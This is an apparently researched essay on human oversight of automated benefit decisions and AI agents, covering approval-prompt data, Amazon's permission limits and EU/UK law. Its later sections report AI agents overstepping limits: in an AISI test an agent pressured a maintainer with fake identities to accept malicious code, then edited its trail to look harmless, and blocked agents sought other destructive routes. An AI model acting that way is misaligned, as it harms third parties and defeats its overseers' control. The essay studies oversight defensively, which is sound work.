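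Suppose the benefits department has a system that is wrong on 416 of 10,000 claims. It is confident about 8,000 claims and wrong on 16 of them (0.2 per cent). It is wrong on 400 of the other 2,000 (20 per cent). The department automates the 8,000 and refers the 2,000 to officers, who catch 70 per cent of the system's errors and overturn 5 per cent of its correct recommendations. The officers miss 120 errors and add 80, so with the 16 automated errors the total is 216.

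| Arrangement | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 416 | 0 | 416 |
| Drowsy review of all claims (c = 20%, f = 0.5%) | 333 | 48 | 381 |
| Same skill as on the referred claims, but reviewing all | 125 | 479 | 604 |
| 8,000 automated, 2,000 referred | 136 | 80 | 216 |

The third row shows an officer who stays alert through all 10,000 claims, and she does much worse than no reviewer at all. She is 14 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. To do more good than harm, she needs a ratio of 4 on the referred claims but 23 across all claims. Part of the benefit of dividing the work therefore comes from keeping people away from decisions they would make worse, whether or not they become more attentive.

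Dividing the work can take more time. Reviewing 2,000 claims at 20 minutes each takes 667 hours, while skimming all 10,000 takes about 400. The result also depends on how well the officers judge the hard cases. If they still overturn 5 per cent of correct recommendations but catch less than about 29 per cent of the errors, they leave more errors than the drowsy reviewer.

### Tests of the division

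The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky tried this kind of routing in an online fact-checking experiment, described in a 2025 working paper. Participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

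The economists' best policy automated the cases on which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's estimate. Nearly all of the gain came from the automation, and showing people the estimate on the remaining cases added almost nothing. If that holds for benefit claims, the department would lose little by hiding the recommendation on referred claims, and the system would not influence officers' decisions on them. The department would have to test this, though, because officers know more about benefits than online participants know about a random statement.

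Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, made a similar case for radiology in 2025. They argued that hospitals should separate the roles of the AI and the radiologist, instead of treating AI mainly as an assistant that comments on every image. In one arrangement, the AI prepares the case, for example by gathering the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In another, the radiologist interprets the image first and the AI helps write the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone and the radiologist handles the others.

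This is a proposal, not a trial. Only allocating cases clearly frees people from checking the machine. A radiologist who receives a prepared history has to trust that the AI left nothing out, just as the benefits officer depends on the records the system fetched for her. A radiologist who signs an AI-drafted report has to proofread it, and may well stop reading closely once the drafts are usually right.

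MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, tested a cautious version of routing on about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group.

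The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because finding more cancers doesn't show that the AI group missed fewer. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, according to results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about a third lower to 18 per cent higher. This met the standard the researchers had set for "no worse". Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without.

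Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are unusually good evidence because they reveal misses even where the AI and the radiologist were both confident. The trial supports having radiologists put less effort into low-risk cases. But a radiologist looked at every mammogram and could see the AI's score, so the trial can't show what would happen if no radiologist read the low-risk ones.

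### Confident errors and hard cases

In a divided system, nobody sees the errors that the machine makes confidently. Suppose a change in the benefit rules raises the error rate on the 8,000 automated claims from 0.2 to 2 per cent. Errors among those claims would rise from 16 to 160, and total errors from 216 to 360. The officers would not notice, because their 2,000 claims would look the same as before.

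A system can assign high confidence to a case simply because its calculation leaves out whatever is wrong with the case. ACC's reviews found that most of the wrong acceptances its staff caught involved an accident that could not have caused the injury. The cover models had no way to detect this. Changing the threshold won't reliably catch such errors, because the score does not reflect them.

Giving people only the difficult cases creates different problems. Frequent errors should keep them alert, but 2,000 hard claims in a row are tiring, and the claims may be hard for people for the same reasons they are hard for the machine. A manager who keeps the old target of 200 claims a day will make the officers nominal reviewers again. New officers may also never learn what an ordinary claim looks like, which would make an odd one harder to recognise.

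### Auditing the cases nobody reviews

The usual response to both problems is to have people re-decide a random sample of the automated cases. The sample has to be random so that it can include cases the system decided wrongly but with high confidence. If the audited claims go into the same queue as the referred ones, officers also see some ordinary cases and stay in practice.

ACC has run checks of this sort. By October 2019 staff had checked about 37,000 accepted claims, at roughly 650 a week, and confirmed that seven acceptances were wrong. That is a rate of about 0.02 per cent, but it may reflect how the checks were done as much as how accurate the system was. A procedure that ACC last edited in 2023 directs staff to claims that scored just above the threshold. This is a sensible way to find out whether the threshold is too low, but it misses any claim that the system wrongly accepted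 with a high score. Staff judge the claim from the information entered at registration, so they can't find errors in that information either.

The checkers' job is also much like that of the officer who watches a reliable machine. If ACC's figure is right, they see one wrong acceptance in about 5,300 claims. Finding only seven errors could mean that the system is very accurate or that the checkers have stopped looking. Planting a few known errors among the audited claims would help ACC tell which is true.

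A department needs a fairly large sample to notice a decline in accuracy. Suppose the benefits department wants to know whether the error rate on automated claims has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. In a random sample of 2,500 claims, it should expect 5 errors at the old rate and 12 or 13 at the new one. If it investigates whenever it finds ten or more, it has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise and about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm. To detect a rise to 1 per cent with similar reliability, it needs only about 550 claims and should investigate if it finds four or more errors.

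Thoroughly checking 2,500 claims takes about 830 hours. The department can spread the work out, but it will then learn of the problem later. If it automates 1,600 claims a day and audits 1 per cent of them, the audit takes a little over five hours a day and about seven months to reach 2,500 claims. Auditing 5 per cent takes six or seven weeks but requires more than three full-time officers.

These figures assume that the auditors are always right. If they wrongly dispute 5 per cent of correct decisions, they will report about 125 errors that don't exist, far more than the dozen real ones. A second person therefore has to decide the disputed claims, ideally without knowing what the system or the first auditor decided. At ACC, a cover assessor investigates any claim that a checker doubts.

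The department should also decide in advance how it will respond to the results. On its consultants' advice, ACC planned to rebuild its models if it found more than 30 wrong acceptances in 20,000 checks. That is about eight times the rate it had found by October 2019, so the department would need a lower limit to get an early warning. If an audit finds a problem, the department should raise the threshold and send more claims to people while it looks for the cause. It can do this only if it has kept enough officers to handle them.

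Even a good audit protects claimants as a group much better than it protects any one of them. If officers audit 1 per cent of automated decisions, 99 out of 100 wrong decisions take effect unchecked. ACC can tolerate that for acceptances, because it can usually revisit them. But nearly every claimant who was wrongly refused would have to notice the mistake and appeal.

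## Does human approval of AI agents work any better?

Audits come too late for some of the mistakes AI agents make. An agent may do something irreversible halfway through a task, so developers commonly design agents to ask a person for approval before taking such an action.

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a language model, that works towards a goal step by step, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Suppose the benefits department tells an agent to clear a backlog of address changes. The agent looks up a claimant, writes to the landlord, reads the reply, corrects the record and moves on to the next claimant. It takes some of these actions without asking and requests an officer's permission for others.

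With a decision aid, the officer can judge each claim separately, but the agent's tenth request depends on nine earlier steps, some of which have already taken effect. If the agent confused two claimants at the second step, the tenth request may still look sensible. If the officer refuses it, the agent may try another way to reach the same result.

The person who answers an agent's approval requests is often the one who gave it the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that she has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. Every request also delays work she wants finished, which gives her a reason to say yes.

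The volume of requests is another problem. If the department runs 50 agents and each makes 20 requests an hour, people have to answer 1,000 an hour. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each. At the benefits officer's pace of 200 a day, the department would need 40 officers who did nothing else.

### How often people say yes

The best figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97 per cent. The later article also reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (instructions to the operating system), and that a quarter of interactive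 sessions began with the requests off.

An approval rate of 97 per cent proves little by itself, because most requests are for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, so they don't agree to everything by reflex. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, not because she has found a mistake.

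Anthropic therefore ran what amounts to a catch trial. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them.

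| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring the testers' approval in addition to auto mode's automatic review would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of auto mode's.

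The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This drop fits the older complacency experiments, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start.

These figures come from the vendor itself and support a change it wanted to make to its product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work might do better. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their mode and flagged sessions aren't typical.

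The testers' false-override rate matters less here than it would for benefit claims, because an agent whose harmless command is blocked usually finds another way and loses only a little time. The main drawbacks of human approval are the time it takes the reviewer and the dangerous commands she lets through. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and she spends ten seconds on each request. If she catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, she works about 20 hours for each one she stops. If she catches 5 per cent, she works about 56 hours. That could still be worth it if the command would have wiped a customer database.

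### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users seem to have reached a similar view of the prompts. In a study of how people use its agents, published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder. Among users with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40 per cent, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 per cent, according to the same summary.

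This could be complacency, or users could be moving their attention to where it does more good. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* favours the second reading, since experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories, leaves three or four sessions running and checks in when he needs to. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to inspecting each review. If he does that reliably, his trust depends on the kind of work, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

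The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer attention than it seems. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, but once they switch the prompts off they can only interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if users paid no more attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Some of the growth in automatic approval may just be people changing a default they never liked, a possibility Anthropic raises in a passage reposted by The Greek Courier (2026).

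To decide between the two readings, researchers would need users' catch rates and false-override rates, with interruptions in place of overrides.

A user who would catch only one in 20 dangerous commands loses little by switching off the approval prompts. But she may not interrupt the agent in time, since it can delete a folder faster than she can read the command. Relying on interruption instead of approval seems sensible when she can undo the agent's actions, or when something else blocks the ones she can't undo.

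### Amazon's two positions

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued against step-by-step approval in a June 2026 interview with The Register, as reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares the reviewer to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day, then to fewer as weeks of false alarms pass without consequences, until she misses a real emergency. He says people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do this well at first, then adequately, and soon poorly. Brandwine calls this normalisation of deviance, meaning that a shortcut becomes normal practice because nothing bad has happened yet.

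In place of human approval, Amazon limits what an agent can do. Bai (2026), in *Amazon*, an Italian report on the interview, describes three layers: absolute bans on certain destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on behalf of a named employee. The employee who deployed the agent is still responsible for any outage it causes, even if she approved none of the steps. The French technology site Clubic quotes Brandwine as saying that humans still make the decisions, but that Amazon wants to spare them the "unfair" position of making the same one repeatedly.

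Limits of this kind, like the automatic recovery system in the F-16, suit dangers that somebody can specify in advance. An agent without permission to delete servers can't delete them, whether or not anyone is watching. The layer that Amazon generates for each task is less reliable, because it depends on correctly interpreting what the employee wanted. Holding someone responsible doesn't undo an outage, but responsibility at least falls on the employee who chose the agent, its task and its permissions, not on a reviewer.

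Brandwine also describes agents that fix on a destructive route, such as deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it. If the system merely refuses permission, the agent looks for another way to reach the same end. A reviewer may therefore have to stop several attempts, and her chance of stopping them all is lower than her catch rate for one. If she stops each harmful attempt with probability c, her chance of stopping n independent attempts is cⁿ. With auto mode's catch rate of 89 per cent, a reviewer would stop all of three attempts about 70 per cent of the time. With the testers' rate of 13.6 per cent, she would do so about once in 400. Real attempts resemble one another, so a reviewer who recognised the first would probably do better than this on the rest. Brandwine says that telling the agent why it may not do something, for example because it would disrupt a live service,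 has led to "dramatically better results", but he gives no figures. Anthropic's auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Three months before the interview, Amazon was reportedly moving the other way. After several outages of its shopping site, it began requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relied on the Financial Times. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that it also told Fortune it requires no such sign-off. CNBC obtained an internal note in which the senior vice-president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, according to *Amazon puts humans further back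 in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon may have added friction other than a sign-off rule, so the reported rule is best treated as disputed.

Other human checks at Amazon are undisputed. After a disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025, Amazon listed mandatory peer review for production access among its new safeguards. AWS, its cloud division, advises customers to have a person approve agent-written changes before they reach production.

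These checks are compatible with what Brandwine says because they apply to a finished change, not to every step towards it. If a team has 500 minutes to review the 50 agents' hourly output, it can spend 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 requests, or ten minutes on each of 50 finished pieces of work, which is long enough to read each one properly. But a review at the end can't bring back what the agent deleted on the way, so the team still needs limits on irreversible actions. OpenAI describes a similar division for its coding agent, which takes low-risk everyday actions freely inside a bounded environment but has to stop for review before riskier ones.

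Amazon says only one of the March outages involved an AI tool. In that outage, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Requiring human approval of the agent's actions wouldn't have prevented this, since the engineer acted on the advice. Amazon also says its systems let the error spread further than they should have, which supports Brandwine's preference for limits that apply whoever makes the mistake.

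### Designing agents around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues agree that approval as developers now arrange it works badly, but they blame the design of the agents. An overseer has to follow plans, commands and explanations that the agent produces faster than she can read. Over time she also loses the skill to judge the agent's work, as Bainbridge warned. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer", and want developers to treat her needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities.

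Some proposed remedies slow the reviewer down at the right moment. An agent might ask her to record her own view before it shows a recommendation, or to state the assumption behind her approval before a risky step. Others reduce the demands on her attention by grouping related actions into one review and leaving checks that need no judgement to software. Employers would rotate people between tasks, have them work regularly without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They would also watch for warning signs, such as review times that stay short while the agent's work becomes more complex.

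That position paper did not test whether its proposals work for agents, and evidence from decision aids is mixed for several of them. Judging first did not help the physicians who listened to heart sounds, and planted errors tend to make people more suspicious of everything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study of developers who use software agents, notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Nobody yet knows how much better people would oversee a well-designed agent.

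Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user is expected to authorise. They accept that better tools and explanations would help, but say these can't eliminate fatigue and that users rarely study explanations closely.

Mitchell and colleagues are closer to Brandwine than they first appear. Their list includes limits on what an agent may do without approval, and Brandwine wants people to make decisions that draw on their strengths. They differ over how much a company can settle in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail, and someone has to assess its behaviour while it runs. That is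 a good reason to keep skilled people near agents, but a weaker reason to have them approve individual commands, because a person who catches one dangerous command in 20 is unlikely to recognise a failure that nobody foresaw.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 a person did stop an agent from doing something its operators had not foreseen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several of them could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project. It used fake identities to press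 the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It also warns that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The maintainer had several advantages over the benefits officer. The code came from a stranger who had no record of thousands of correct contributions. Turning down a proposed change is an ordinary part of a maintainer's job, and continuing to refuse it did not set back the maintainer's own work. A developer approving her own agent's requests is in almost the opposite position on each point.

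The case shows that human distrust can still stop a capable agent, but not how often it will. One success in one attempt is compatible with a catch rate as low as 5 per cent. The maintainer was a stranger and not part of AISI's safeguards, so an organisation that counted on such a person being wary would be relying on luck. AISI itself learned of the agent's actions when its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine.

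### When the system influences its reviewer

After someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The benefits system's wrong recommendations can mislead an officer, but they don't change in response to her doubts. An agent that communicates with its reviewer can give reasons, leave out awkward details or ask again in different words, so the share of problems the reviewer catches depends partly on what the agent does.

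Training could produce a similar effect even when an agent is not deceiving its overseer. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves whatever is confident and easy to skim, and developers then treat her approvals as evidence of good work. Training on those approvals would favour output that discourages scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not claim that it has been measured in agents, but they cite evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them. Developers could guard against it by checking approvals against independent audits before using them in training.

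Anthropic limits the agent's influence by withholding its arguments from the model that reviews actions in auto mode. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. In Anthropic's tests, a version that included them was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A department could try the same with people by showing an officer the original instruction and the proposed action before any justification. But the officer would lose context, and a shell command alone means little to somebody who doesn't program.

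It is also harder to know how reliable an agent is. A benefits system handles much the same kind of claim every day, so its past error rate is a fair guide to its future one. An agent may meet a task unlike any in its tests, and its mistakes may be unlike the ones its reviewer has practised on. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to measure this mismatch between mistakes and practice for AI systems that write software and the people or programs that check it. The measure is the share of the system's own flaws that the reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently planted flaws that the reviewer misses. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the system's errors, and a higher ratio means that the two share blind spots.

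Auto mode allows a rough comparison of miss rates on planted and real cases. It missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands planted in the testers' sessions. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, it missed 17 per cent, about 1.6 times the rate for planted commands. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 per cent, and Anthropic may have changed the system between the tests, so the two rates could easily be the same. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A trial that plants only obviously dangerous commands would seldom reveal that weakness in a model or a human reviewer.

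Ghanem also warns that a reviewer built from the same kind of model as the agent may share its errors, and that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it either. A single error rate is therefore less useful for deciding whether to let an agent act alone than it is to the benefits department. It would be safer to ask what the agent could damage if it made a mistake that nobody had tested for. For example, if the agent that updates addresses has no access to payment records, it can't cancel a payment, even if an officer approves its request to do so.

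## What does the law do about a reviewer who only approves?

Many rules on automated decisions cover only those that a machine makes alone. An officer who approves every recommendation may therefore take the system's decisions outside these rules, even though she changes none of them. If her approval is enough to do that, a department can avoid the rules by employing someone to approve whatever the system recommends.

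As a result, claimants can be worse off with a nominal reviewer than under open automation. In the European Union, a department that openly automates its refusals needs legal authority to do so. It must also explain the system's logic to claimants who ask and let them put their case to a person. A department with a nominal reviewer could argue that these requirements don't apply to it, even though its system decides just as much. Its claimants would still have whatever appeal the benefits law gives them.

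### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In practice, a benefits department would need an authorising law, because it has no contract with claimants and their consent would mean little if the alternative was to go without an income.

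The word "solely" seems to exempt decisions with a nominal reviewer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed that exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

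The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so an organisation can't wait for a complaint before complying.

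The CJEU treated the score as the decision, and no person had taken part in calculating it. The court did not examine how carefully anyone at the bank had considered OQ's application. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the responsible person has real power to decide otherwise.

The ruling applies less clearly to the benefits office. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a department that runs its own system can explain it to claimants. The CJEU also took its account of how lenders behave from the German court, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, so it never had to decide how much reliance on a score is too much. But a department that calls its system's recommendation merely "preparatory" is trying to evade the law in the same way that concerned the Court. A judge would probably treat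 a refusal as automated if the reviewer only approved the system's recommendation.

Recognising strong reliance is a harder problem. The officer who catches three of the day's four errors and overturns two correct recommendations agrees with the system on 97.5 per cent of claims, while her colleague who approves everything agrees on 100 per cent. A court that looked only at these rates could hardly tell the two officers apart, and might treat the careful officer's decisions as automated too. It would learn much more from what each officer does when the system is wrong, but an individual claimant cannot obtain that evidence.

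Article 22 still applies in its present form, but it may change. The European Commission has proposed turning it into a list of the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, notes that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

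### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. On paper, this closes the loophole, because a reviewer's click no longer counts unless her involvement is meaningful.

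The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI*, a legal guide for employers, the law requires active and genuine human involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The benefits officer who approves all 200 claims acts before the decision takes effect and has the authority to overturn it. She fails only the requirement for active and genuine involvement, which is the hardest for an outsider to check. The final guidance, which Hogan Lovells (2026) expected in summer 2026, may differ from the draft.

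The Act also made it easier to automate openly. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the rules have moved from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that the rules remain stricter for decisions that use "special category" data, such as health records. The benefits department could therefore automate a decision that depends on income more easily than one that depends on a disability.

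This approach gives a department less reason to pretend that its officers make the decisions. If it automates openly, it can reassign those officers to hear claimants' objections. But as with any appeal, the safeguards mainly help the claimants who object.

Many organisations may be making automated decisions without admitting it. The ICO examined more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A clearer definition won't help much unless the regulator checks what reviewers do.

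### Article 14 and the duty to "remain aware"

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI in certain regulated products and AI used in listed areas such as education, credit scoring and public services. For these systems, Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the benefits example, the supplier is the provider and the department is the deployer.

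These duties do not apply yet. They will start in December 2027 for the listed areas, which include benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on these new fixed dates on 7 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*), and final adoption of the amendments followed on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

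Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act calls this tendency automation bias, using the term broadly enough to include complacency. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find two main problems with the provision.

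Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, but the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. The supplier of the benefits system designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the department decides that each officer must process 200 claims a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2), read together with Article 14, also obliges deployers to address the causes they control. That seems sensible, because otherwise the Act would hold nobody responsible for the workload. But Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias, and a deployer could argue that lawmakers left it out deliberately.

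It is also unclear whether making the officer aware of automation bias is enough. A provider might display a warning when she logs in and consider the duty done. Since warnings and training have done little to reduce the bias in experiments, she would probably miss as many errors as before. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider has to find out whether its measures work. If awareness doesn't reduce the bias, they argue, providers and deployers must take proportionate steps that research supports.

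The drafting history offers some support for a narrower reading of Article 14(4)(b). In an earlier opinion, the Parliament cited experiments and called for safety by design and meaningful oversight, based on appropriate training, to "overcome" automation bias. The final Act left out that passage and mentions only awareness. A provider may therefore be able to satisfy Article 14(4)(b) by doing fairly little. It would still have to meet Article 14's general requirement of effective oversight, and a warning that officers ignore would not meet it.

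The Act mentions the bias towards following a system but not the bias towards rejecting it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest lawmakers may have preferred to tolerate mistaken reversals to keep humans in charge of decisions. Both warn that providers could respond by designing systems that encourage people to overrule the recommendations. For the benefits department, that could easily increase errors, because nearly all of its system's recommendations are right.

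Some systems may escape Article 14 altogether. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide for itself that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an assessment a person has already completed, "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system anyway, and that nobody checks the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale. A nominal reviewer could then help to take a system outside the very rules that are supposed to prevent nominal review. (The exception doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so the benefits system would probably still count as high-risk.)

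### Proving that a reviewer deferred

Breaching Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, but a regulator must first prove the breach. One wrong approval proves very little, since even an attentive officer misses some errors. Researchers usually establish a bias through experiments, but repeating an organisation's review process as an experiment would take a lot of time and money. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect regulators and courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the organisation told its reviewers and how quickly they decided.

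Time stamps would expose an officer who approves a claim every three seconds, but not one who keeps each file open for two minutes without taking it in.

People may also disagree about whether the system was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment. A supplier calls its system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has not relied heavily on such percentages. Nobody can show that the reviewer was wrong to accept the selection without establishing that it was unfair. This is less of a problem for the benefits department when the system misreads a payslip, but a similar problem arises when a claimant asks for an exception.

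Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that the best approach might be to test each oversight arrangement, but they expect little willingness to require such tests everywhere because of the cost. Catch trials, which plant errors among the recommendations, would provide some of that evidence at lower cost. A department that can report how many planted errors its officers caught, and how many correct recommendations they overturned, is much better placed to show that its oversight is effective than one that has only training certificates.

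Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a department could meet its duties under Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act and still make decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR treats as automated, because the system's output determines the result.

### Which responses the rules permit

| | Keep the reviewer | Automate fully | Change the job | Withdraw the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, but nominal review may count as automation | Only under an exception, which for benefits means an authorising law | Yes, but any decision left to the system alone needs an exception | Yes |
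| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, but nominal review counts as automation | Yes, with safeguards and stricter rules for sensitive data | Yes, on the same terms as full automation for the system's part | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, if oversight is effective | Probably, if someone can still oversee the system effectively | Yes, if oversight remains effective | Yes |

The AI Act entry for full automation is uncertain because Article 14 requires effective oversight of the system, which need not mean approving each decision. It might be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when necessary (a human "on the loop").

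Article 22 also doesn't distinguish between granting and refusing a claim. Both have legal effects, so a European department that copied New Zealand's accept-only system would probably still need an authorising law.

If the department can't get its officers to question the system and has no legal authority to automate the decisions, both keeping the officers as nominal reviewers and removing them would probably breach Article 22. The department then has to withdraw the system until it obtains that authority, unless it can give officers decisions that they really make themselves.

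### Green's survey of 41 policies

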